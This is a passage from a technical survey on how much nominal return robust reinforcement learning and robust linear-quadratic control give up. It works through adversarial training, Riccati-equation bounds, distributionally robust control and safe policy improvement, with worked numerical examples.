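| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adversarial training lowered the nominal return by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, but it raised the lowest return under attack on every robot, by 922 to 4,755.

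These figures do not measure the loss that robustness requires, because adversarial training did not find the policy with the best worst-case return. On all four robots, the bilevel method produced a policy with a higher return both without an attack and under the worst of the six attacks. A robust policy therefore does not have to give up 72% on HalfCheetah, though a stronger attack could still change the worst-case comparison.

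### How adversarial training gets stuck

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to how the algorithms search. Under intrinsic attacks, both kinds of training have the same global optimum, the nominally optimal policy, but PPO stops where no small change to the policy helps. Li and colleagues prove, under several smoothness assumptions, that the average squared gradient of the worst-case return over $K$ training steps shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, apart from an error that depends on how precisely the algorithm finds the worst attack. A small gradient does not guarantee a high return, so training may still stop at a policy with a low one.

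The adversary makes such stopping points more common. Fragile policies lie between the robust ones, and their worst-case return is much lower than their nominal return. Training may therefore have to pass through policies that do worse under attack to get from a poor robust policy to a good one.

In a small example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Action A always leads to state 2, and action B always leads to state 1. In state 1, A gives a reward of 0 and B gives 0.4. In state 2, A gives 1 and B gives 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, A is the best action in both states. Showing the agent one state in place of the other therefore never changes the best action, so the attack is intrinsic, and always taking A has an expected return of 9.5 with or without it.

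A policy that takes A with the same probability $p$ in both states has a return of

$$\frac{0.4+0.6p}{2}+9\big(0.4(1-p)^2+p^2\big).$$

This is 3.8 at $p=0$, falls to 2.9 near $p=0.27$, then rises to 9.5 at $p=1$. Standard training can move away from the policy that always takes B by raising the probability of A only in state 2. Once the agent reliably collects the reward there, going to state 2 from state 1 becomes worthwhile.

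In adversarial training, if the policy takes A more often when it observes state 2, the adversary shows it state 2 while it is in state 1, where A does not yet raise the return. The policy has two probabilities of taking A, one for each observed state. The adversary can also show the same state throughout, so the worst-case return is never above that of a policy that uses either one of these probabilities everywhere. The return of such a policy is lowest near 0.27, so training that only increases the worst-case return cannot move either probability past that point. For example, a search that starts with both probabilities at 0.2 never reaches the optimum.

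Li and colleagues construct their own two-state problem, with a similar result. Adversarial training can stop at a robust policy whose return, measured from the lowest possible return, is less than half that of the policy from standard training. Training from about a third of the initial policies ends at such a point. They also prove that the set of robust policies can be connected only through a single policy, so that removing it splits the set in two. Training that keeps to robust policies would have to pass through exactly that policy to get from one part to the other.

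It is less certain that the four robots have a shared optimum. Their actions are continuous, so nearby states rarely have identical best actions. Computing an intrinsic neighbourhood also requires $Q^*$, which is unknown for these tasks. Robustness may therefore require giving up some of the nominal return that adversarial training loses, although the bilevel results show that most of this loss is avoidable.

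### Training against a weaker adversary

Li and colleagues' bilevel method replaces the strongest adversary with one that ignores return. At each state, this adversary picks the false observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The policy then maximises its return under these observations. Zhang and colleagues use the same divergence as a penalty, whereas Li and colleagues use it only to choose the attack.

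In the two-state problem above, the weaker adversary swaps the two states whenever the policy treats them differently. Training therefore improves the same return as standard training, but with the observation labels swapped. It can raise the probability of A one state at a time until the policy always takes A, and no intrinsic attack can lower that policy's return. More generally, the weaker adversary preserves the shared optimum under intrinsic attacks, because none of them lowers the return of the nominally optimal policy.

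To justify the choice of adversary, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an attack computed by gradient steps reduces the policy's return. To leading order, the reduction is at least a constant times the divergence that the attack causes in the policy. The bound does not show that the observation with the largest divergence is the most damaging, since that observation might only make the policy switch between two equally good actions.

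On its own, the bilevel method raised the nominal return over adversarial training by about 75% on Hopper, 104% on Walker2d, 156% on HalfCheetah and 113% on Ant. The lowest return under attack rose by about 4%, 173%, 209% and 61% on the same four tasks. The version in the table also includes the standard training objective, with a weight the designer chooses.

Adding that objective raised the nominal return on two robots but reduced their lowest return under attack. On Walker2d, the nominal return rose from about 4,270 to 4,732, while the lowest return fell from about 3,470 to 2,699. On HalfCheetah, the nominal return rose from about 3,610 to 4,837, and the lowest return fell only slightly, from about 3,330 to 3,181. Both returns improved on Hopper and Ant. A designer may therefore still have to choose between nominal and worst-case return, but the trade-off is much milder than with adversarial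 training.

Li and colleagues also added the standard objective to adversarial training, which tests whether the weaker adversary matters. This alone restored most of the nominal return. On Hopper, the nominal return rose from 2,101 to 3,699, and the lowest return under attack rose from 1,001 to 1,130. Compared with this combination, the bilevel version had a nominal return 0.4% lower on Hopper, 3.2% lower on HalfCheetah and 6.8% lower on Ant, but its lowest return under attack was 19%, 193% and 138% higher, respectively. The weaker adversary thus mainly improved robustness.

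Without an attack, the full bilevel method's return was 20% higher than standard training's on Hopper and 2% higher on Walker2d, but 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. The difference of 357 on Ant is small compared with the standard policy's standard deviation of 1,308 across test episodes.

### When robust training costs nothing or even helps

The loss in the theorems is never negative, because it is measured against the best possible nominal return. The loss measured in experiments can be negative, because ordinary training rarely finds the best policy and robust training sometimes finds a better one. Zhang and colleagues saw this with DDPG, an algorithm that learns one action for each state. One version of their penalty raised the median agent's nominal return from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant and from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d. It lowered the return slightly on Hopper, from 3,302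 to 3,128, and on a reaching task, from −4.37 to −5.24.

On the simple task of balancing a pendulum, the agent scored 1,000 with and without the penalty. Under the strongest of five attacks, the ordinary agent's score fell to 92, while the penalised agent still scored 1,000.

The evidence from video games is firmer, because their actions are discrete and a program can sometimes prove that no permitted attack changes the chosen action. Zhang and colleagues ran such a program on agents trained with their penalty, permitting attacks that change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. On Pong, the agent scored 21, the maximum, and the program certified every action in the test games. No attack of this size could have lowered the score in those games, so the agent gave up no return there for robustness.

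On Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the program also certified every action, but the certified agent scored 30 while the ordinary one scored 34. An agent trained with a less strict form of the penalty scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 under one. On BankHeist, the program certified 98.4% of the robust agent's actions. That agent scored 1,235 without an attack, compared with 1,308 for the ordinary agent, and about 1,232 under attack, compared with 56. A robust policy therefore need not score more than about 12% below the ordinary agent on Freeway, or about 6% below it on BankHeist if the attacks there were close to the worst possible.

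Li and colleagues used their zero-loss theorem to develop a training method for games. An ordinary Q-learning update assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state. Their update assumes that the agent will receive the most damaging false observation and take the action that looks best from it, and it uses that action's value in the true state. They attribute the fragility of ordinary agents to learned action-values that are accurate on average but badly wrong in some cases, so they train the network to reduce its largest errors.

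They also bound how far repeated updates of this kind can end up from $Q^*$. For smooth environments, the remaining error is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\big(L_r+\gamma C L_P\big),$$

where $L_r$ and $L_P$ are the smoothness constants of rewards and transitions, and $C$ is the larger of the initial guess and the largest possible return. With both constants equal to 1, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $19{,}800\,\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=1/255$ the error could be as large as 78, when no action-value exceeds 100.

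The method performed much better than this bound suggests. On four Atari games, with five training runs each, agents scored nearly the same with and without a ten-step attack throughout training. The fragility gap was therefore small under that attack, but this comparison does not measure how much nominal return the agents gave up.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, covers many kinds of disturbance besides false observations. It tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with five training runs per algorithm. It applied 220 perturbations and grouped the results into four levels of severity. Returns are scaled so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns for each task.

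Chen and colleagues found that robust algorithms outscored standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level of disturbance and by 5.1 points at the most severe, while the scores of both groups fell as the disturbances grew. If robustness greatly reduced nominal return, the robust algorithms should have done worst, relative to the standard ones, at the mildest level. This evidence is indirect, because even the mildest level includes a disturbance. The lead also partly reflects the strength of the standard algorithms on which the robust ones build. For example, many robust algorithms that learn from fixed data scored about the same as the algorithms they extend.

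## Linear-quadratic control, where the loss is bounded from both sides

When a neural network policy loses return after robust training, it is hard to tell how much of the loss is necessary for robustness and how much comes from the training algorithm. Linear-quadratic control avoids this problem because the best nominal policy and the robust policy can each be found by solving an equation. In this setting, there is also a proven lower bound on the loss from robustness, as well as an upper bound.

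### The nominal and the robust controller

The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's deviations from its intended position and speed. A control $u_t$ changes the state according to

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + d_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices, $w_t$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$ in every direction, and $d_t$ is a disturbance chosen by an adversary. Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t$, so $Q$ sets the price of deviations and $R$ the price of control effort. Performance is the long-run average cost per step, so there is no discount factor. The loss from robustness is the robust controller's nominal cost minus the lowest possible nominal cost.

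Without an adversary, the best controller is linear, $u_t = K_*x_t$, with

$$K_* = -(R+B^\top P_*B)^{-1}B^\top P_*A.$$

The matrix $P_*$ solves the Riccati equation

$$P_* = Q + A^\top P_*(A+BK_*).$$

Substituting the formula for $K_*$ into this equation gives the Bellman equation for quadratic costs. The number $x^\top P_*x$ is the extra total cost of starting in state $x$ instead of at zero, like the bias function for average reward. The nominal cost is $\sigma_w^2$ times the trace of $P_*$.

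Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, add an adversary that sees the state, the control and the current noise before it picks $d_t$. It maximises the cost but pays a price of $\lambda^2\|d_t\|^2$ for each disturbance. The best controller against it satisfies the same equations with a larger matrix $M$ on the right-hand side:

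$$P = Q + A^\top M(A+BK_\lambda),\qquad M = P + P(\lambda^2I-P)^{-1}P,$$

$$K_\lambda = -(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA.$$

Here $P$ determines the cost assigned to the current state, and $M$ determines the cost assigned to the next state before the adversary pushes it further from zero. A solution requires every eigenvalue of $P$ to be below $\lambda^2$. Otherwise the adversary could raise the cost without limit, even after subtracting the penalty on its disturbances.

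If the system starts at zero and there is no noise, the total cost under $K_\lambda$ is at most $\lambda^2$ times the total squared size of the disturbances, so a smaller $\lambda$ gives a stronger guarantee. The controller with the smallest achievable level, $\lambda_\infty$, is called the H-infinity controller. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, $K_\lambda$ approaches $K_*$.

A designer may prefer to limit the adversary to an average squared disturbance of $b$ per step. Lee and colleagues prove that the best controller for this problem is $K_\lambda$ for some $\lambda$, which a binary search can find. Unlike the nominal controller, this $\lambda$ depends on the noise. The value gap is still an upper bound on the loss, because the adversary can always choose $d_t = 0$.

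### An exact formula for the loss

Completing the square in the Riccati equation gives, for any state and control,

$$x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru + (Ax+Bu)^\top P_*(Ax+Bu) = x^\top P_*x + (u-K_*x)^\top(R+B^\top P_*B)(u-K_*x).$$

The last term is the price of using $u$ instead of the nominal control for one step.

Suppose the controller is $u = Kx$, with no adversary, and average both sides over the states it visits in the long run. The next state is $Ax+Bu$ plus noise, so the average of $(Ax+Bu)^\top P_*(Ax+Bu)$ is the average of $x^\top P_*x$ minus the nominal cost. The averages of $x^\top P_*x$ cancel, as the bias function did earlier, which leaves

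$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma(K)\,(K-K_*)^\top(R+B^\top P_*B)(K-K_*)\big),$$

where $\Sigma(K)$ is the long-run covariance of the state under $K$, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries.

This identity is exact for every controller that keeps the state from diverging, even one far from $K_*$. When a controller is close to $K_*$, halving the difference between them cuts the loss to about a quarter. The loss is also larger when the state varies more, because the two controllers' corrections then differ by more.

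### One state and one control

Let $A = B = Q = R = 1$ and let the noise have variance 1. The nominal Riccati equation reduces to $P_*^2 = P_*+1$, so the nominal cost is 1.618 and $K_* = -0.618$. In each step, the nominal controller removes about 62% of the deviation.

At $\lambda^2 = 10$ the robust equations give $P = 5/3$, $M = 2$ and $K_\lambda = -2/3$. The state's variance under this controller is $1/(1-1/9) = 1.125$, so the identity gives a loss of

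$$1.125\times(0.667-0.618)^2\times2.618 = 0.007,$$

and the nominal cost rises to 1.625. The worst disturbance adds 20% to whatever the next state would have been. Its average squared size is 0.048 per step, about a twentieth of the noise variance.

The table shows three robustness levels and the adversary budget $b$ that matches each. The last two columns give each controller's worst-case cost against an adversary with that budget.

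| $\lambda^2$ | $b$ | $K_\lambda$ | Nominal cost | Loss from robustness | Worst-case cost, robust | Worst-case cost, nominal controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.009 | −0.641 | 1.620 | 0.0016 | 1.977 | 1.979 |
| 10 | 0.048 | −0.667 | 1.625 | 0.0070 | 2.476 | 2.489 |
| 5 | 0.337 | −0.725 | 1.650 | 0.0323 | 4.317 | 4.439 |

The first doubling of $1/\lambda^2$ multiplies the loss by 4.3, and the second multiplies it by 4.6. Both factors would be 4 if the loss were exactly proportional to $\lambda^{-4}$.

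At $\lambda^2 = 10$ the value gap is 0.858, more than 120 times the loss. Almost all of the gap is damage that the adversary does to both controllers, so it is a poor measure here of the return given up for robustness.

As $\lambda^2$ falls to 2, the lowest achievable level, $K_\lambda$ approaches $-1$. At that limit, the controller cancels the whole deviation at every step. This is the most cautious controller in the family, yet its nominal cost is 2, only 24% above the optimum. It also reduces the largest possible ratio of total cost to squared disturbance from 3.618 under the nominal controller to 2.

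### Upper and lower bounds

For systems with many states and controls, Lee and colleagues bound how far the two controllers can differ and put the result into the identity. For large enough $\lambda$, their bounds have the form

$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\lambda^4}\ \le\ \text{loss from robustness}\ \le\ c_2\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\nu\,\lambda^4},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on other properties of the system. The exponent comes from $M$, which exceeds $P_*$ by an amount of order $1/\lambda^2$. The difference between the controllers has the same order, and the identity squares it.

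The number $\nu$ is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\ell}A^tBB^\top(A^t)^\top,$$

which measures how strongly controls can push the state in each direction within $\ell$ steps. If some direction is hard to reach, $\nu$ is small and the upper bound is large. The number $\eta$ is the largest singular value of a similar sum, extended over all future steps, with $A+BK_*$ in place of $A$ and the identity matrix in place of $B$. It measures how much disturbances build up while the nominal controller is running.

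Systems whose controls act strongly in every direction therefore give up little performance for robustness. The loss is large when disturbances accumulate under the nominal controller and the controls can act on the affected directions. The full theorem accounts for the controls' influence by multiplying the second gramian by $B^\top$. A separate part of the system that the controls cannot influence may raise $\eta$ without adding to the loss.

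Weakening the control in the scalar example shows the effect of $\nu$. Reducing $B$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers $\nu$ by a factor of 100 and raises the nominal cost to 10.51. For an adversary with nearly the same budget as before, about 0.047, the matching level is $\lambda^2 = 200$. The robust controller then raises the nominal cost by 0.74, or 7%, compared with 0.4% when $B = 1$. It also gains more, lowering the worst-case cost from 27.4 to 25.3.

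The lower bound also contains the smallest singular value of $A+BK_*$, so it is zero if the nominal controller cancels the state completely in some direction. In the scalar example, this happens in the limit as the penalty on control effort goes to zero. Both controllers then remove the whole deviation in one step, so they are the same and no return is lost.

The lower bound is much tighter than the upper bound. At $\lambda^2 = 10$, with $B=1$, the true loss is 0.0070. The lower bound is 0.0028, and the upper bound, with the constants from the 2022 proof, is about 500. The upper bound still gives the right power of $\lambda$ and shows that poor controllability is a danger, but a designer is better off calculating the loss from the identity.

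Lee and colleagues tested the trend on an integrator, a two-state system in which the control changes the second state, which moves the first with strength $\rho$. As they reduced $\rho$ from 1.2 to 0.3, the gap between the nominal and robust controllers' costs widened steadily. The costs themselves did not always fall as $\rho$ rose, because a stronger link also transmits more of the disturbances.

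They also simulated a Boeing 747 in flight with a linear model. Under ordinary noise, the robust controller's cost was close to the nominal controller's. The robust controller had the lowest cost of the four controllers tested both when the noise had a slowly varying mean and under the worst-case disturbance it was designed for.

### Why a small change of policy costs so little

The loss is quadratic even under nonlinear dynamics if the nominal return has a smooth maximum. The slope of the nominal return is zero there, so moving a policy parameter by a small amount $h$ lowers the return by about $ch^2/2$, where $c$ is the curvature. The worst-case return at a fixed radius usually has a nonzero slope at the same point, so a small move in the right direction improves it in proportion to $h$.

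How far the robust policy moves depends on the radius $r$ of the perturbation set. Suppose the adversary lowers the return by $r$ times a sensitivity $S$, and that moving the parameter by $h$ lowers $S$ by $gh$. The robust policy maximises

$$-\frac{ch^2}{2}+rgh,$$

so it chooses $h = rg/c$. Its loss is $r^2g^2/(2c)$, and its sensitivity is lower by $rg^2/c$. The value gap is still roughly $r$ times the original sensitivity, which is why it can be so much larger than the loss.

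The improvement in worst-case return over the nominal policy is also $r^2g^2/(2c)$. For very small perturbations, the designer therefore gives up about one unit of nominal return for each unit of worst-case return gained. In the table, the ratio of worst-case gain to nominal loss falls toward one as $\lambda$ grows, from almost four at $\lambda^2 = 5$ to about 1.3 at $\lambda^2 = 20$.

This argument works only if the policy can change gradually and the nominal return curves downward around its maximum. With finitely many actions, a tiny increase in the radius can make the robust policy switch actions, as in the jump from 0 to 2 in the risky and safe example.

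Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a similar result for decisions made once, using historical data. Their adversary reweights the data and pays a penalty based on a $\phi$-divergence. For small values of a robustness parameter $\theta$, the worst-case objective is approximately

$$\text{mean reward}-\frac{\theta}{2\phi''(1)}\times\text{variance of the reward}.$$

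If the reward is smooth and strictly concave, the robust decision moves in proportion to $\theta$. With plenty of data, the mean reward falls only in proportion to $\theta^2$, while the variance falls in proportion to $\theta$. Variance matters because the mean of a widely spread reward is sensitive to errors in the probabilities. In the control problem, $1/\lambda^2$ corresponds to $\theta$, which explains the factor $\lambda^{-4}$ in the loss.

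For a ten-asset portfolio with 50 months of data, Gotoh and colleagues estimated that $\theta=3$ would reduce the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its mean by 0.07%. In a classification problem with breast-cancer data, $\theta = 0.2$ reduced the variance by 33% and improved the average score by 1.1%. The average can improve because the ordinary solution is fitted to a finite sample and is not optimal for new data. This improvement tends to be small and disappears as the sample grows.

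They warn against choosing the radius by convention, because the usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% gave very conservative decisions in the portfolio problem. The theorem covers only small $\theta$, and their experiments suggest that at larger values the mean falls faster while the variance hardly improves.

### When the controller sees only part of the state

So far, the controller has observed the whole state exactly. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, give the controller only a noisy measurement $y_t = Cx_t + \text{noise}$, which the adversary may also disturb. The nominal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies $K_*$ to the estimate, and these two steps can be designed separately.

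With an adversary, estimation and control can't be solved separately, because the best disturbance depends on both the estimation error and future costs. Finding the robust controller therefore requires solving a set of coupled Riccati equations. Lee and colleagues know of no algorithm that provably solves them, but their method of updating one part at a time works well in practice.

Their analytical bounds cover control with a fully observed state and prediction of the state without control, but not this full problem. For control, they restate the upper bound with corrected terms and the same power of $\lambda$. For prediction, they bound the loss using the same controller-difference identity, with the controller replaced by the filter's gain, which is the weight the filter gives to each new measurement. The upper bound on the prediction loss becomes large when observability is poor, meaning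 that some part of the state barely affects the measurements.

The lower bounds for prediction are weaker. When the adversary disturbs only the state, the general lower bound is uninformative for large $\lambda$ because it becomes negative. A separate lower bound for a single state and a single measurement was close to the true loss in a test at $\lambda = 4$, but the matching upper bound was too large by several orders of magnitude.

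In experiments with the integrator where the controller observed only the first state, reducing $\rho$ reduced both its control over the system and its information about the state. The trade-off between nominal and worst-case cost then became more severe than for control or prediction alone.

In another test, a camera watched one point on a pole that a moving cart had to balance. The lower this point was, the less the image showed about the pole's angle, and the more nominal performance the robust controller gave up in the linear model. But in simulations with the true nonlinear dynamics, the robust controller had a much lower cost than the nominal one at all three camera positions, even though the only disturbance was a little random noise. The nominal controller was optimal for a linear approximation of the pole, and robustness also protected against the error in that approximation.

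### When the noise distribution is uncertain

In distributionally robust control, the adversary instead chooses the noise distribution in advance, within a stated distance of a nominal distribution, and cannot react to the state. If the controller sees the state exactly and the noise has mean zero and is independent over time, the same controller is optimal for every noise distribution, as Taşkesen and colleagues note. The nominal controller is therefore already robust, and the loss is zero.

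When measurements are noisy, the filter depends on the noise distribution. Taşkesen and colleagues prove that the worst distribution is Gaussian, with variances at least as large as the nominal ones in every direction. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a noisier system. If the adversary multiplies all the variances by the same factor, the filter does not change, because it depends only on the size of the state noise relative to the measurement noise.

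Increasing the assumed noise variances unequally also adds little error. Suppose a state follows $x_{t+1} = x_t+w_t$ and a sensor measures it with added noise, and both noises have variance 1. The best filter predicts the next state with an error variance of 1.618. A designer who wrongly assumes a state noise variance of $4/3$ gets 1.625, which is 0.4% worse. These figures match those in the control example because the two problems have the same Riccati equation.

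This helps explain why Taşkesen and colleagues found almost no nominal loss in their 2025 experiments. They tested ten random two-dimensional, two-step problems with both Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler sets, varying the radius from 0 to 10. The robust policy's advantage over the nominal one in worst-case cost grew with the radius. These problems are too short to show much about how errors might build up over a long horizon.

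In the two-dimensional random control problems in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, making the adversary's penalty 2.5 times as large cut the improvement in worst-case cost by a factor of 2.4, while the nominal loss fell from 0.008 to 0.000. Because the tests used a fixed grid of perturbations, the improvement should shrink in proportion to the change in the controller (a first-order effect) and the loss with the square of that change (a second-order effect).

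Independence over time is a strong assumption, since gusts of wind and errors in demand forecasts tend to persist. In *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) let the adversary correlate the noise across steps in any way that keeps the distribution of the whole noise sequence within a single Wasserstein ball around the nominal one. They prove that the best policy is still a linear function of the measurements plus a constant. In their experiments, this policy had a lower cost than the nominal controller when the noise was correlated and only a slightly higher cost when it was uncorrelated.

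Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, give an upper bound for linear controllers and a Wasserstein ball of order 2. Let $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest standard deviations of the nominal noise in any direction. For noise with mean zero, an adversary with radius $\delta$ can raise the cost of any linear controller by at most a fraction

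$$\frac{\delta\,(2s_{\max}+\delta)}{s_{\min}^2}.$$

Applied to the nominal controller, this fraction also limits the value gap and the loss, both relative to the nominal cost. If both standard deviations are 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 21%.

Martin and Belgioioso use this result to compare the robust controller with the best controller for the true noise distribution, which may lie anywhere in the ball. With high probability, the excess cost grows at most linearly in $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small and at most quadratically when it is larger. The linear upper bound is compatible with a second-order loss. If the two controllers differ by an amount proportional to $\delta$, the true excess should shrink with $\delta^2$, faster than the bound.

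## What approximate value functions and limited data add to the loss

In linear-quadratic control, a designer can compute the robust policy exactly from a known model. Most learned policies instead rely on a network that approximates the action-values and a nominal model estimated from data. The errors in each lower the return even when nothing disturbs the agent. Robust planning sometimes reduces this loss.

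### Errors in the learned action-values

An agent that knows $Q^*$ exactly, and takes the best action for the state it observes, loses at most $2L_Q\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to false observations. Suppose it has a learned function $Q$ instead, which is within $e$ of $Q^*$ for every state and action. The proof for exact action-values then changes in one place. Let $\hat s$ be the observed state, $a^*$ the best action at the true state, and $\hat a$ the action that $Q$ ranks highest at $\hat s$. Since $\hat a$ need not be the best action at $\hat s$, the middle step becomes

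$$Q^*(\hat s,\hat a)\ \ge\ Q(\hat s,\hat a)-e\ \ge\ Q(\hat s,a^*)-e\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,a^*)-2e.$$

Moving between the true and the observed state still costs $L_Q\varepsilon$ each way, so each decision costs at most $2(L_Q\varepsilon+e)$. Over all discounted steps this gives

$$J_0(\pi^0)-J_U(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2(L_Q\varepsilon+e)}{1-\gamma}$$

for the agent's policy $\pi$. The proof uses the smoothness of $Q^*$ only, so the learned function may be as jagged as it likes within its error band.

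Without an attack, the bound is $2e/(1-\gamma)$, and a problem with one state can reach it. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.98 per step, and the learned function undervalues the better action by 0.01 and overvalues the worse one by 0.01, so $e=0.01$. The two actions then look equally good, and an agent that always picks the worse one loses 0.2 in return at $\gamma=0.9$.

A designer can't measure $e$ directly, because $Q^*$ is unknown, but can check how nearly $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation. If substituting $Q$ into the right-hand side changes it by at most $b$ anywhere, then $e\le b+\gamma e$, because the substitution shrinks differences by a factor of $\gamma$. So $e\le b/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss bound multiplies $b$ by the squared horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a Bellman error of 0.001, the bound allows a loss of up to 20 out of a possible 100.

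### Why a small average error is not enough

Training usually reduces the average error over the data, whereas $e$ is the largest error anywhere. Li and colleagues, whose zero-loss theorem covers attacks that leave the best action unchanged, show that this difference can be decisive. They measure error in the $L^p$ norm, which averages the $p$-th power of the error and takes the $p$-th root of that average. A larger $p$ puts more weight on large errors, and $p=\infty$ gives the largest error.

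There is a decision problem in which, for any finite $p$, some function $Q$ has an arbitrarily small $L^p$ error, but almost every state has a damaging false observation within $\varepsilon$. Without an attack, the agent chooses wrongly in only a tiny share of states. If the largest error is small, the vulnerable states in the same problem have a total length of only about $2\varepsilon$, plus a term proportional to that error.

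The betting problem, where the agent bets on the sign of a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the learned function is exact except in 20 intervals of width 0.0001, centred at $\pm0.05, \pm0.15,\dots,\pm0.95$, where it swaps the values of the two bets. These intervals cover 0.1% of the range, and the average error is 0.001. At $\gamma=0.9$ the agent earns 4.99 without an attack, against a best possible 5. But every $x$ is within 0.05 of one of the intervals, so an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.05$ can reverse every bet and reduce the return to $-5$. If the error were at most 0.001 everywhere, the bound above would limit the total loss to 1.02.

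Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the Bellman error. In some problems, a small average of any finite power of this error does not guarantee that the largest error in $Q$ is small. A small maximum Bellman error does guarantee it, even if the error is weighted by how often the policy visits each state-action pair, provided that all the weights are above some positive constant. This coverage condition is hard to meet for an agent that soon stops visiting bad states.

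The theorem proves only that such functions exist, and training may not produce them. Still, the Pong agent that lost every point after tiny pixel changes behaved much as if it had learned one.

### Planning with an inaccurate simulator

Now suppose the agent can optimise exactly, but in a simulator whose transition probabilities differ from the true ones. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a designer who ignores the error and plans as if the simulator were right. If every row of the simulator is within total variation distance $\sigma$ of the truth, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting policy falls short of the true optimum by at most

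$$\frac{2\gamma\sigma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)}.$$

This is exactly twice the worst-case gap that Lobel and Parr derive for a single policy. The factor of 2 appears because the simulator can undervalue the best policy and also overvalue the one that the designer picks. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the limit is 1.65. Mastin and Jaillet also treat undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, where they give an example that reaches their bound, with one undervalued path and one overvalued path.

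Robust planning removes one of the two mistakes. If the perturbation set contains every model within the simulator's known error, it also contains the true model. The same chain of inequalities then holds with the true model as the unperturbed case, so the loss is at most the fragility gap of the truly optimal policy. Only the error along that policy's path matters. The simulator may overestimate another policy's return, but that policy's worst-case return cannot exceed its true return, because the adversary can choose the true model.

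Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, turn this into numbers. They let the error $\sigma(s,a)$ vary between states and actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bounds become

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\sigma(s,a)\quad\text{(simulator)},\qquad \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\sigma\quad\text{(robust)},$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average error over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. If that average is 0.01 and some rarely sampled action has an error of 0.5, the robust bound at $\gamma=0.9$ is 1.8. The simulator bound is 90, when no return exceeds 10.

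A small example shows the difference. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and its effects are known exactly from the data. An untried action gives a reward of 1 and then leads to an absorbing state with no reward, but the simulator wrongly predicts that the agent stays in place. At $\gamma=0.9$, the simulator's optimal policy takes the untried action, with a predicted return of 10 and an actual return of 1. The robust policy takes the familiar action and gets a return of 9, the best possible. If the simulator had been right about the untried action, the robust policy would have given up 1 by avoiding it.

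### Improving on a policy already in use

Companies and hospitals often already use a policy, called the baseline, and want to replace it only with one that is sure to be at least as good. Chow and colleagues assume the designer knows the baseline's true return, typically because the baseline generated the data. Their algorithm deploys the robust policy if its worst-case return is higher than the baseline's return, and otherwise keeps the baseline. The loss is then at most the smaller of the robust bound above and the baseline's own loss.

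They also propose a method that has the same guarantee but takes less computation. It subtracts a penalty from each reward and then plans in the ordinary way. The penalty is very conservative. For rewards centred on zero with a range of 1, it is $\gamma\sigma(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.99, almost the whole range, when $\gamma=0.99$ and the error $\sigma(s,a)$ is 0.01. The robust method finds an improvement whenever this method does, and can also find one when this method does not.

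If the baseline's return is also uncertain, a cautious designer might compare the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which this test makes the wrong choice. Depending on which of two models is true, the new policy returns 11 or $-9$, and the baseline returns 10 or $-10$. The new policy is better by 1 in either model, but the test rejects it because its worst case, $-9$, is less than the baseline's best case, 10.

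Their remedy is to compare the two policies in the same model:

$$\max_\pi\min_{u\in U}\big(J(\pi,u)-J(\pi_B,u)\big),$$

where $\pi_B$ is the baseline. The baseline itself scores zero, so the solution can never be worse than the baseline in the true model. In the loss bound, the average error along the baseline's path now adds to $\bar\sigma$, because the comparison involves both policies. Petrik and colleagues give an example showing that the bound is tight.

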